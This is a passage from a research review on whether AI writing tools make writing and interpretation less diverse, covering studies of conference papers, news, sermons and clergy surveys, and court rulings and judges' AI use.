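That conclusion is too strong if meaning includes interpretation. A score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated texts, and changing one sentence of a long text would barely change the score. The sermon that switches interpretations in its last line would probably pass this test, and so might the student essay in which a grammar correction reversed the comparison. Four team members also read and compared 20 pairs of stories and rated nearly all of them very similar, but they were checking the information in the stories, not the interpretation.

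In the other two studies, models rewrote texts by people whose age, politics, personality or moral values were known. Programs trained to infer these traits from the original texts were about six percentage points less accurate, on average, on the rewritten ones. Their errors were systematic. For example, they more often labeled Republican members of Congress as Democrats after rewriting. Some associations remained, including the one between religious words and a concern for moral purity.

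In an interpretive tradition, this could reduce variety between communities. Baptist and Catholic sermons might become harder to tell apart by style, even if the preachers still disagreed about the parable.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer baseline. It covers the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Papers for the 2024 conference were due in September 2023, so 2024 was the first conference year for which many authors could have used a chatbot. The main comparison is therefore between 2021–23 and 2024–26.

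Vocabulary became more varied. MTLD, which measures how long a text runs before its words start to repeat, rose by 18.9%. The variation in sentence length within a paper did not change, which is evidence against AI having made the rhythm of the prose more uniform. The papers also became harder to read, with longer words and more information in each noun phrase. This shift in word choice began around 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

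To test for convergence between papers, Kosch and colleagues looked for shared phrases. They drew 25 papers from each year, cut them to their first 2,000 words and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. They repeated this 60 times for each year and averaged the results. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, was between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025, and fell to 0.39% in 2026.

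The rise began three conferences too early for chatbots to have started it. The fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. Kosch and colleagues treat that year's figures as provisional, because several measures jumped only in 2026 and some of the change may come from how the publisher produced the papers. Much of the increase in vocabulary diversity also depends on 2026. The typical MTLD, a measure of that diversity, was 93.6 in 2020, 91.8 in 2023 and 128.9 in 2026. The fall and the increase in vocabulary diversity are the two findings that count most against homogenization, and both rely heavily on the provisional figures.

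The phrase measure also doesn't capture how widely a shared phrase spreads. It counts a phrase once it appears in two papers, so a phrase that spread from two papers to twenty would not change the result. Standard text can easily distort the measure too. An earlier version showed a decline in shared phrasing that came from a copyright notice, which the publisher had printed in most papers one year and few the year before. Court rulings contain plenty of standard text that could cause the same mistake.

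### News, chat messages and native languages

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words that models favor, such as "delve", rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text. This increase is about seven times the difference between two random halves of a single year's articles, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

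MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, rose by about 19%, while two other measures barely changed. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that models replace repeated words with synonyms, which would raise MTLD in particular. They doubt that any of the three measures can detect homogenization across a large collection. They compared only two years, so they couldn't tell whether vocabulary was already changing before ChatGPT.

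Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, tracked messages on the chat platform Discord and computer science papers from 2021 to 2024. They judged style with two language models, one trained only on text from before 2022 and the more recent Llama 3. If Llama 3 predicted a text much better than the older model did, they counted the text as closer to AI style.

By mid-2023, this measure had risen by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers, then fell part of the way back. Doshi and Li think that writers began to avoid phrases that sounded like AI. Alternatively, later texts may have been harder for the recent model because they discussed events that were not in its training data. The measure tracks changes in the average style, not how much the writers differed from one another.

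Doshi and Li's analysis of individuals is more relevant to diversity. Among 2,100 Discord users who wrote both before and after ChatGPT's release, 18% had moved toward AI style and 21% had stayed away from it. Another 41% changed their style moderately but wrote more about AI, and the rest fitted no group. If some writers move toward a common style while others stay where they are or move away, a pool of writing can become more varied even as AI use spreads. Doshi and Li did not measure whether this happened. They also identified the groups with a clustering program rather than by asking people whether they used AI.

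In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) measured a difference between communities by training programs to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a paper in English. The programs chose among eight groups, which included British and American English. If the groups' writing converges, the guesses should get worse. The test used 1,200 abstracts on language technology from three periods: up to 2015, 2016–22 and 2023–25.

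The better program was right 72.8% of the time in the earliest period, 65.0% in the middle one and 63.3% in the latest. Only the first fall was statistically significant. It coincided with the arrival of good machine translation around 2016, which many non-native speakers could have used. Japanese and Korean authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors did not. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use different models, which would fit the idea that separate tools keep communities distinct, but they have no data on what the authors used.

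### Why experiments and archives disagree

Experiments mostly find that AI makes writing more alike. The archives give a mixed picture, partly because their measures make different comparisons.

| Study | Measure | What it compares | Change after ChatGPT | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | Variance of complexity | Texts with one another | Fell in all three collections | Wording and style |
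| Kosch and colleagues | MTLD | Words within one text | Rose 18.9% | Wording |
| Kosch and colleagues | Shared four-word phrases | Texts with one another | High until 2025, lower in 2026 | Wording, some style |
| Fitterer and colleagues | Three measures of vocabulary | Words within one text | One rose, two barely changed | Wording |
| Doshi and Li | Closeness to AI style | Writers with their own past | Rose, then partly fell back | Style |
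| Utami and Sasano | Guesses of native language | Communities with one another | No significant change | Wording and style |

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of Kosch and colleagues and those of Sourati and colleagues, which Kosch and colleagues present as a contradiction, comes from the choice of measure. MTLD measures the variety of words within a paper, while the variance measures differences between texts. For example, ten sermons might have MTLD scores spread between 60 and 100, with an average of 80. If editing with a chatbot moved all ten scores to between 93 and 97, with an average of 95, vocabulary would be 19% more varied within the sermons, but the sermons would be more alike. Something similar happened in the data of Sourati and colleagues, where the average level of the features rose while the variance fell.

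Different measures can't fully explain the gap between experiments and published writing, because Utami and Sasano found such a gap using a single measure. They had models rewrite the abstracts from 2016–22 and had the same programs guess again. The programs' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.16 and 0.29. Scores for published abstracts changed by less than 0.02 between that period and 2023–25.

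Partial adoption is a plausible reason. Utami and Sasano call their rewriting results an upper bound, because many authors don't use a model and those who do seldom have it rewrite a whole abstract. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024. If a model had fully rewritten a fifth of the abstracts, the scores would have fallen by roughly 0.03 to 0.06. With 400 abstracts per period, the study could easily have missed a fall of that size, so its result is compatible with either a modest effect of AI or none.

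Authors and reviewers may also undo some of what a model does. Kosch and colleagues consider this a likely reason that published papers did not narrow as experiments would predict, but nobody has tested it directly because none of the archives contains drafts. The rate of "delve" in CHI papers rose ninefold between 2022 and 2024 and returned to its old level by 2026, which could mean that authors learned to delete the word. But "underscore", another word common in model output, kept rising. Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing some of the best-known words. Even if authors did delete such words, this would do little to restore their original arguments.

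Researchers have tested changes in topic more thoroughly as an explanation. A program could distinguish CHI papers published in 2021–23 from those published in 2024–26 using only words such as "of" and "across", so the change in style was not just a result of more papers about AI. The rise in shared phrases also remained when Kosch and colleagues removed every phrase with AI vocabulary. Topic is a more serious problem for the news comparison, because the events of 2018 and 2024 differed and Fitterer and colleagues did not match the articles by subject.

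Authorship is the weakest point in most of these studies. The number of CHI papers grew from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors must have been new. Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same authors over time, but they argue that turnover is unlikely to be the sole cause because CHI had replaced its authors several times before without a change this large. Doshi and Li followed individuals but reported how each one's style had changed, not whether the group had become more alike. None of the archives shows whether the same writers grew more similar to one another, and the Reddit and Stack Exchange tests that control for text length don't answer that question for edited writing either.

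### What the archives can say about readings

None of these studies coded interpretations, and most of the texts could not have been coded that way because people writing Reddit stories or conference papers rarely interpret the same text.

Findings about style don't show whether interpretations have become more or less diverse. A chatbot could bring ten sermons on the Good Samaritan to the same level of complexity without changing any preacher's interpretation. Ten other preachers might use a rich vocabulary and share hardly any phrases, yet all preach charity.

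The archives offer some evidence that language models have influenced professional writing. The frequency of words typical of these models rose almost as much in CHI papers that never mention language models as in those that do. If preachers and judges use AI in similar ways, such words should become more common in their texts too. That would be a reason to check whether their interpretations had also changed, but it would not show that they had.

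If polishing leaves meaning intact, as the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues suggests it might, a pastor who writes her own sermon and asks a chatbot only to smooth the prose would keep her interpretation. Any loss of interpretive diversity would then have to come from pastors who ask a chatbot what the parable means before they start writing. Researchers can't distinguish these two uses by studying archives of finished texts. A scan for words typical of language models could even miss the second, more important use, because a pastor who takes her interpretation from a chatbot and writes every sentence herself may leave no trace of AI in her wording.

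## Sermons and commentary on scripture

No published study appears to have measured whether sermons or commentaries on scripture became more or less varied as clergy adopted AI. Such a study could draw on existing surveys, which show roughly how many American pastors use AI, and on large collections of sermons from before and after late 2022.

### How many clergy use AI

According to ChurchTechToday's *2025 State Of AI In The Church National Survey Results Are In*, 61% of 594 church leaders used AI tools weekly or daily, up from 43% in 2024. ChurchTechToday, a website about church technology, ran the survey with Exponential AI NEXT, which trains churches to use AI, and they recruited respondents through an open web form. The page for the next edition, Exponential's *Third Annual National Survey On AI In The Church*, describes the ideal participant as someone who knows AI tools for ministry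 or wants to. Pastors with no interest in AI had little reason to respond. ChurchTechToday says the sample is large enough for 95% confidence, but that calculation assumes a random sample. Only 39% of respondents were lead or senior pastors, although The Christian Post reported the result as a finding about pastors.

"Use" of AI is a broad category that could include grammar checking, since Grammarly was the second most popular tool. Among respondents who prepare sermons, 64% used AI somewhere in the process, up from 43% a year earlier, but nobody asked them where. In ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church*, with 509 responses, weekly or daily use reached 78%, while the figure for sermon preparation stayed at 64%. The trend is uncertain because different volunteers may answer each year. The organizers also say that daily use, at 43%, is nearly double the 2024 rate, but ChurchTechToday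 put that rate at 13% when it reported the 2024 results.

Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the sample closest to random. In September 2025, interviewers phoned 1,003 pastors from a stratified random sample of Protestant churches. Ten percent said they regularly used AI for ministry, 32% were experimenting with it, and 56% did not use it.

Three months later, only 13% of the 442 Protestant pastors in Barna's *New Research* said they did not use AI at all. Adoption could hardly have risen that fast. Barna's figures include using AI for graphic design and office emails, so a pastor who had made one poster with AI could count as a user and still tell Lifeway that he was ignoring it. Barna also surveyed pastors online, with quotas for church size, denomination and region, and pastors who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with new software.

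What pastors use AI for matters more to interpretive diversity than how many use it overall. In Barna's survey, 24% of pastors wrote or edited sermons with AI and 36% used it to research biblical or theological topics. The research figure may matter more, since pastors are most likely to pick up an interpretation while doing research. Neither figure has a comparable earlier one. Barna compares the 24% with a 2024 result of 12%, but acknowledges that the earlier question was about feeling comfortable with AI-written sermons, not about using them.

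In the same survey, 60% of pastors wanted AI to explain all the major interpretations of a contested passage without choosing one, and 10% wanted it to say which is correct, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*. These are stated preferences, and nobody has checked them against what pastors actually ask AI. Daniel Copeland, Barna's head of research, fears that thousands of pastors who lean on the same tools will end up "converging on the same quick, easy answers", but this is a prediction rather than a measurement of sermons.

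There seem to be no comparable adoption rates for imams or rabbis, only anecdotes. *The 'AI revolution' is here. Could it soon be leading Friday prayers?* (Jamal, 2023) opens with a Friday sermon on piety written by the chatbot and describes British imams considering the technology less than three months after ChatGPT's release. In Jewish Action, a magazine for Orthodox Jews, Rabbi Penner recalls using AI to find prayer services in four cities while he was traveling during a period of mourning, which has no bearing on how he reads the Talmud.

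### Collections of sermons

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, has built three of the most useful collections. Its staff describe them in *The Digital Pulpit* (2019), *Pastors Often Discussed Election, Pandemic and Racism in Fall of 2020* (2021) and *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026). *Political Speech in Religious Sermons* (Boussalis, Coan and Holman, 2020) analyzes another collection, which political scientists assembled. The largest Jewish collection comes from the Jewish People Policy Institute in Israel, and Sales reported on it in *What did an AI analysis of 4,440 sermons reveal about the rabbinate*.

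| Collection | Size | Dates | Where the texts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, first study | 49,719 sermons, 6,431 churches | April 7 to June 1, 2019 | Websites of a sample of churches on Google Maps |
| Pew Research Center, second study | 12,832 sermons, 2,143 congregations | August 31 to November 8, 2020 | Church websites |
| Boussalis and colleagues | Over 110,000 sermons, more than 5,000 pastors | A 15-year period before the 2020 study | Sermons by a broad set of American pastors |
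| Sales | About 4,400 sermons, 34 synagogues and rabbis | Mostly October 2021 to October 2024 | Online recordings, and copies from 11 Modern Orthodox rabbis |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 715,688 radio recordings, not all of them sermons | July 2025 | Web streams of English-language religious stations |

So far, researchers have mostly used these texts to study topics and vocabulary. Boussalis and colleagues found political content in more than a third of the sermons. Pew's first study found that the typical Catholic homily lasted 14 minutes and the typical sermon in a historically Black Protestant church lasted 54 minutes. It also found that 90% of sermons named a book of the New Testament, while 61% named a book of the Old Testament. These findings don't show how preachers interpreted the passages.

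Each collection also has faults that matter more for a study of readings than they did for its original purpose. When Pew Research Center staff checked their 2019 program against church websites, it had collected half of the sermons posted there and correctly dated 75% of those. A wrong date can attach a sermon to the wrong Bible passage, so researchers would have to confirm the passage from the sermon's text. Large and urban churches are over-represented. Pew published only aggregate results to protect the clergy's privacy, so anyone who wants to code the sermons would probably need its cooperation.

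Pew's program also could not reliably separate a sermon from the service around it. In the 2020 collection, prayers, scripture readings and communion distinguished the Christian groups far more than anything they said about politics. The analysts therefore cut the transcripts into 250-word segments and examined only those on the topic under study. Without a step like this, a measure of similarity would mostly reflect the liturgy. It would also rise whenever more churches posted whole services, as many did during the pandemic.

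Anyone can download the radio transcripts, and July 2025 included a Good Samaritan Sunday, but there is no matching collection from an earlier July. Each recording lasts 15 minutes, while the median evangelical sermon in Pew's first study lasted 39. The 785 streams fed more than 2,000 stations, so a researcher who counted by station would count many of the same broadcasts more than once. Speaker labels start afresh with each recording, which makes it hard to follow a preacher from one recording to the next. A sermon may also be much older than its broadcast date, since stations still carry the Bible lessons of J. Vernon McGee, who died in 1988.

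The rabbis' sermons are easier to compare from year to year than the Christian collections, because most synagogues repeat the same Torah readings every year instead of every third year. The collection covers roughly one annual cycle before ChatGPT and two after it, with an average of about 28 sermons a week. But one earlier cycle is not enough to show a trend, and the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 falls in the middle of the later period. About half the sermons dealt with politics before the attack, and more than two-thirds were about the situation in Israel after it. The researchers coded the texts with ChatGPT, which at first classed most sermons as opening with a religious theme because it counted the greeting "Shabbat shalom" as one.

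Digital libraries of commentary are much larger, but most of their contents are far too old for a before-and-after study. Bar-Ilan University's Responsa Project contains tens of thousands of responsa, which are rabbis' written answers to questions of Jewish law, from more than a thousand years, and charges for full access. Sefaria offers free, downloadable Talmud commentaries. Altafsir, a Jordanian website, has dozens of Qur'an commentaries that are free to read. Verse-by-verse commentaries suit comparison in one respect, because they all interpret the same lines. They could show how much readings varied between schools and centuries. To test for an effect of AI, researchers would have to add dated responsa and commentaries from the last fifteen years or so, including work by obscure writers, because a library that adds only successful commentaries would miss most of the variety.

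### Matching sermons by passage

The Revised Common Lectionary, which many Protestant churches follow, has a three-year cycle of readings, and the Good Samaritan falls in Year C, the third year. Pew collected its first set of sermons during a Year C too, but stopped six weeks before the Sunday assigned to the parable.

Year A may be the better choice for a full study. It ran in 2016–17, 2019–20, 2022–23 and 2025–26, each time starting in Advent, and the 2022–23 round began three days before ChatGPT's release. One of its Lenten readings comes from the third chapter of John's Gospel. Nicodemus, a Pharisee, visits Jesus at night, and Jesus tells him that nobody can see the kingdom of God without being born "again" or "from above" (the Greek word can mean either). Churches following the lectionary heard this on March 12, 2017, March 8, 2020, March 5, 2023 and March 1, 2026. The 2020 reading came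 just before the pandemic closed most American churches. By the 2023 reading, ChatGPT had been out for only three months, so few sermons can have depended on it. The passage therefore gives three rounds for a baseline and one from a time when many pastors were using AI.

A second passage can help identify the pandemic's effect. In the parable of the laborers in the vineyard, from Matthew 20, an employer pays men who worked for one hour as much as those who worked all day. It came up on September 24, 2017, September 20, 2020, September 24, 2023 and September 20, 2026. The 2020 date falls within Pew's second collection, when 83% of congregations heard at least one sermon that mentioned the pandemic. If interpretations of the parable became less varied in 2020 and recovered in 2023, while interpretations of the Nicodemus passage held steady over the same rounds, the pandemic would be the likely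 cause.

Coders should record a sermon's interpretation of a passage separately from its application. Pew quotes a Catholic homily from the week of the 2020 election that told parishioners to be like the wise virgins in Matthew 25, with extra oil for their lamps, in the face of the pandemic and "a messed up presidential election". The homily applied the passage to current events but kept a very old interpretation, that Christians should be ready when the Lord calls.

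A codebook for Nicodemus might start with four readings:

- The new birth is a personal conversion.
- It is baptism, because Jesus speaks of water and the Spirit.
- The heart of the passage is God's love for the whole world.
- Nicodemus is a model of faith that comes slowly, since he reappears later in the Gospel.

Coders would mark the reading that the sermon defends and, separately, any others it mentions. Sermons that set out several readings and recommend none need a separate code. Such sermons could become more common if pastors use AI in the way most of them told Barna they would like to, and forcing coders to choose one reading would hide the increase. Some preachers will have chosen the day's passage from Genesis or Romans instead. Researchers should leave their sermons out of the pool but still count them, because a chatbot could also influence which passage a pastor picks.

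Podcast feeds are probably the best source of sermons, since Pew's program could extract them directly, with little room for error. Researchers would need churches whose archives go back to 2017. That favors stable churches with some money, which limits how far the results generalize, but following the same churches is better than comparing one set in 2017 with another in 2026.

Some churches may have changed preachers in those nine years, particularly United Methodist ones, whose bishops move pastors from church to church, so two analyses are necessary. One would cover every sermon from the chosen churches, including those by guest preachers, to measure what congregations heard. The other would follow individual preachers wherever they went and exclude guests. It should also flag old sermons, because a pastor who reuses a 2017 sermon in 2026 makes diversity appear to have held up but provides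 no evidence about how people write with AI.

A pastor might read an AI-written draft word for word or abandon it after the first page, so a manuscript may differ from the sermon as delivered. Recordings are the better source for studying interpretations because they contain what the congregation heard. Where a manuscript also survives, comparing the two would show whether preachers change the interpretation as they speak or only the phrasing. Researchers should not mix manuscripts from one round with recordings from another. They should also transcribe all the audio again with the same program. Pew used Amazon's transcription service in 2019, while Bestvater and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's Whisper in 2025. A change of software could easily produce a small change in the transcribed vocabulary even if preachers' language stayed the same.

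Researchers need to ask preachers what they used AI for, because public statements are not enough. In ChurchTechToday's 2026 survey, 46% of respondents said their churches had not disclosed AI use to the congregation in any form. Asking each week would be best, because few pastors will remember in 2026 how they prepared a sermon in 2023.

Even a well-run lectionary study might find little, because churches that follow the lectionary include some of the slowest to adopt AI. Lifeway Research found that 8% of Lutheran pastors used AI regularly and 24% were intentionally avoiding it. In Holiness churches, which grew out of a Methodist revival movement and mostly don't follow the lectionary, 18% were regular users. Nonusers also dilute any effect. A hundred preachers might divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four readings, with 24% of each group writing with AI, as in Barna's survey. If half the users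 with a less common reading switched to the most common one, the effective number of readings would fall by only about 5%.

### What preachers shared before AI

Before chatbots, preachers usually had other people's interpretations to draw on. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of official homilies, which clergy without a license to preach had to read aloud. Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs still distributes a Friday sermon to the country's mosques. Where every imam delivers the same text, AI can't reduce the variety any further. American pastors have more freedom, but they have long used commentaries, denominational study guides and weekly preaching websites. Pew mentions sites such as SermonCentral, where pastors share the text of their sermons.

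A chatbot should therefore be compared with whatever it replaced. Ten preachers might once have relied on three weekly newsletters, with four following one and three following each of the others. If each newsletter favored a different reading, the effective number of readings was about 3. If all ten preachers now take their reading from one chatbot with one favorite answer, the number drops to 1. But if all ten had used the same newsletter, the chatbot would not reduce the number, and it might even add a reading or two. A study that assumed preachers used to work alone would misjudge the chatbot's effect in both cases.

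Pastors also combine older sources with AI. An NPR story about clergy and AI describes a Lutheran pastor who gave ChatGPT the week's reading together with blog posts she admired. Her sermon might resemble a colleague's because both used ChatGPT or because both read the same blog. Copeland notes that commentaries have biases and blind spots too, and that pastors with seminary training have learned to weigh one against another. This is a reason to expect some interpretive diversity to survive, provided that pastors treat a chatbot as one more commentary and not as a replacement for the others.

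Researchers could try to separate these influences by applying the sermon codebook to the preaching guides published for each Nicodemus Sunday. They would also repeatedly ask each chatbot that pastors were using at the time what the passage means, and code the answers the same way. If AI is changing interpretation, sermons by pastors who use it should have moved away from the guides and toward the chatbots' most common readings between 2023 and 2026, and sermons by nonusers should have moved less. The comparison would be imperfect because people who write the guides may now use AI too, and a pastor who has never used ChatGPT could pick up its reading from a website.

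The guides and sermons may survive in archives, but the chatbots' answers mostly won't. Companies retire old models, and nobody can then generate the answers a pastor would have received in March 2023. The next lectionary year begins on November 29, 2026. A researcher who saved a few hundred answers for each Sunday from then on would have a record that doesn't exist for earlier years.

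## Court rulings and legal commentary

Courts keep a fuller record of disagreement than churches do. In the US federal system, the losing side in a trial court can appeal to one of 13 appellate courts, most of which cover a region called a circuit. Three judges usually hear the appeal. In many cases they publish their reasons, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. No study appears to have examined whether judges' readings of statutes have become less varied since some judges began using AI, but researchers could use these records to find out.

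### What researchers can count

A dissent usually sets out a reading or an argument that the majority rejected. A concurrence, in which a judge accepts the result but gives separate reasons, can be just as useful because it may defend a second reading even when all three judges agree on who wins. Official statistics are a poor source for either. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec compared the text of appeals opinions since 1971 with the courts' administrative records in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026). The records listed about 14,000 cases with a dissent, and they found roughly 13,000 more.

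Dissent also depends on which judges sit together. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec measured how often judges dissented from decisions that went against the usual leaning of their appointing president's party. The rate was about 2% when all three panel members were appointees of the same party, and about 5% when the other two were appointees of the opposite party. If appointments changed a court from an even party split to 70–30, the share of one-party panels would rise from 25% to 37%, and dissents could become rarer without any judge's views changing.

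Publication rules also affect the measured dissent rate. If a court published 1,000 opinions, 60 of them with a dissent, and then stopped publishing 300 of the unanimous ones, its measured rate would rise from 6% to 8.6%.

Dissents don't capture disagreement between panels, which can lead to a conflict between circuits. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes one such conflict over the Federal Magistrate Act of 1979. The Third Circuit held that the act lets a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, decide a bankruptcy appeal if both parties consent and the district court refers it. The Seventh and Tenth Circuits had read the act differently. Such conflicts are the closest legal equivalent to ten preachers disagreeing about one parable, because several courts have interpreted the same words. With two courts on one side and one on the other, the effective number of readings is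 1.9.

The number of open conflicts can fall because the Supreme Court has settled some of them, or rise because Congress has passed new statutes. A better measure would be the effective number of readings for each question that has reached at least three circuits. This would still exclude questions that only one circuit has decided.

Researchers can also code interpretive method, the kind of reason a judge relies on. A textualist asks what the words of a statute ordinarily mean and may consult a dictionary, while a purposivist asks what the legislature was trying to achieve. Methods were converging before AI. *CuRIAM* (2023), which presents a collection of Supreme Court opinions annotated for interpretive language, cites scholarship finding that textualism has become dominant over the past few decades. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds support for textualism across the Court, though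 it says the conservative justices have embraced it "at least in their statements".

Researchers using a short baseline could easily mistake part of a longer cycle for a new trend. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) recounts the conventional history, in which American judges read statutes freely before the Civil War, literally from then until the First World War, and freely again for much of the twentieth century. Judges' methods are also an imperfect guide to their readings, because two textualists can use the same dictionary to defend opposite meanings.

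The spread of cited authorities is easier to measure, and a reader of the Slaw column on judges and AI proposed tracking it. Citations were already very concentrated before chatbots. In *AutoLAW* (2021), the 5,000 passages that federal judges cited most often made up less than 0.5% of all cited passages but received 19% of the citations. Some of this concentration comes from routine cases, where judges keep quoting the same sentences on points such as when a case can end without a trial. A rise in routine cases would increase the concentration. Citation counts also don't show whether two judges cited a precedent for the same reading or for opposite ones.

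*When Common Law Ages* (2024) uses citations to measure whether a decision displaces the older cases it builds on. Across nearly four million US opinions from 1800 to 2000, it finds growing inertia. The analysis stops at 2000 because the method requires about 20 years of later citations for each case. Researchers using it could not assess rulings from 2025 until about 2045.

Researchers can compare judges who hear similar cases. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) assembled 112,312 civil cases from federal trial courts and confirmed that the courts assign cases to judges at random. With random assignment, lasting differences in how often judges rule for plaintiffs must come from the judges rather than their cases.

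The raw differences partly reflect chance, however, and chance matters less as caseloads grow. For example, ten judges might have underlying rates of ruling for plaintiffs with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If each decides 50 cases, the observed standard deviation will be about 10 points. With 200 cases each, it will be about 8. A court whose caseload grew would look more consistent even if its judges were as divided as before, so researchers need to subtract the chance component. The comparison also covers only outcomes, and judges can reach the same outcome through different readings.

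### A database of appeals opinions

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's figures on dissent come from a new database of about 440,000 cases. It covers every published opinion of the 12 regional appeals courts from 1892 to 2025. The previous standard source, the Songer database, has about 23,000 hand-coded cases and stops in 2002.

Qwen3-235B, a language model that anyone can download, coded the opinions in about a week for roughly $3,000. The researchers asked the model for facts, such as the area of law, the type of party whose interests were at stake and the outcome, rather than whether a ruling was liberal or conservative. A program then determined that from the facts, using the rules that human coders had used. Under those rules, a win for the taxpayer in a tax case counts as conservative, whoever the taxpayer is.

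| What the model coded | Agreement with the Songer database |
|---|---|
| Which side won | 92.9% |
| Broad area of law | 90.2% |
| Exact type of outcome | 87.0% |
| Type of party that appealed | 85.7% |
| Liberal, mixed or conservative ruling | 81.9% |
| Preliminary issues, such as the right to sue | 76.9% |
| Narrow area of law (more than 200 categories) | 54.1% |

Some of the disagreements are probably human mistakes. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec used the courts' administrative records as the standard, the model was right about the outcome 88.9% of the time, and the Songer coders were right 88.3% of the time. For the area of law in civil cases, the figures were 87.0% and 85.6%.

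The model did much worse on rare categories. It recognized 98% of criminal cases but only 40% of due process cases and 16% of privacy cases. A model could also do poorly at recognizing rare interpretive methods.

The main validation does not cover interpretive method, although the database has two of the things researchers need to code it. It lists the legal provisions at issue in each case, so researchers could pool all the opinions on one clause. It also separates majority opinions, concurrences and dissents, which researchers would have to code individually because a dissenter may appeal to a statute's purpose when the majority relied on its wording.

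They would then need a codebook. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) offers a good model. For most types of legal argument, its guidelines give a description, subtypes, typical and borderline examples, and phrases that usually signal the type, such as "unambiguously worded" for an argument from the literal text.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's approach suggests using a model to identify specific features of an opinion rather than to label it textualist. These features could include whether the opinion quotes a dictionary, cites a committee report or states the statute's purpose, and which of these reasons the judge treats as sufficient. A fixed rule would then assign an interpretive method based on these features. As in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, there should be a category for passages that use none of the methods, since many opinions deal only with procedure.

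As with sermons, researchers would have to check the model against a hand-coded sample that includes rare interpretive methods and covers the periods before and after 2022. If chatbots tend to write that a statute's language is "plain", AI-assisted opinions could contain more textualist phrases even if the judges' reasoning hasn't changed.

A code for interpretive method would not record which meaning a judge gave a provision. For that, researchers would need a separate codebook for each contested provision, listing the meanings judges have given it. This is a lot of work, so a first study might cover only a few dozen provisions that several circuits have interpreted.

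The database also excludes unpublished opinions, which lack the force of precedent. The administrative records contain about 2.4 million appeals since 1971, only about 12% of which led to a published opinion. If judges use AI mainly for routine cases, most of the effect would be outside the database.

### How much judges use AI

The best evidence on adoption is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), an email survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. According to LawNext, a legal technology website, the survey ran in December 2025, and 61.6% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work. About 22% used one weekly or daily.

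Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. With so few, the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as about 6%. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and some may have been reluctant to admit to drafting with it. Only six appeals judges responded, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts in Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's database.

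If the figure is roughly right, AI drafting can hardly have changed the variety of published rulings by the end of 2025, and rulings up to then might serve as part of a baseline for studying its effects. They would be a less reliable baseline for studying the effects of AI legal research, because 30% of the judges used AI for research and about 40% said that others in their chambers did. A judge who writes every word may still cite only the cases a research tool ranked highest. A randomized experiment with Wikipedia articles on Irish judgments has shown that an online summary can influence which precedents judges cite.

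Some judges weren't sure what their staff did with AI. One described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI for one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake.

Any early effect might be easiest to find in bankruptcy courts, where 32% of the judges used AI weekly or daily, compared with 14% in district courts. Bankruptcy judges also interpret the same federal code nationwide, so it would be fairly easy to collect opinions on the same provision.

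### AI text in complaints and law reviews

AI can also influence a ruling through the documents parties file. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California ran 1,600 random federal complaints through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase.

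Judges respond to the arguments in front of them, so if many plaintiffs take the same theory of a statute from a chatbot, even judges who don't use AI will discuss that theory more often and may discuss others less. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced an argument from a chatbot through a complaint into a ruling.

The same study found a change in the docket that could be mistaken for convergence. People without a lawyer filed about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. In Vermont, their filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, nearly all of them requests to make the immigration agency act on a delayed application. Vermont's rulings must have become much more alike on average because so many people asked the court for the same thing. Researchers would avoid this mistake by comparing rulings only within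 one type of claim.

Legal scholars, who write commentary on the law, also seem to be using more AI. Julian Nyarko ran articles from leading law reviews through the AI detector Pangram, which found signs of AI text in nine of 273 articles from 2025 (3.3%) and 25 of 165 from 2026 (15.2%). Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) quotes his results.

AI wrote a much smaller share of the text than those percentages, an estimated 0.20% of the words in 2025 and 1.10% in 2026. Pangram classed 64.6% of one article as AI-written, and if all the articles were equally long, it would account for more than a third of the AI text in 2026. Four of the 25 articles had AI text only in the abstract or summary.

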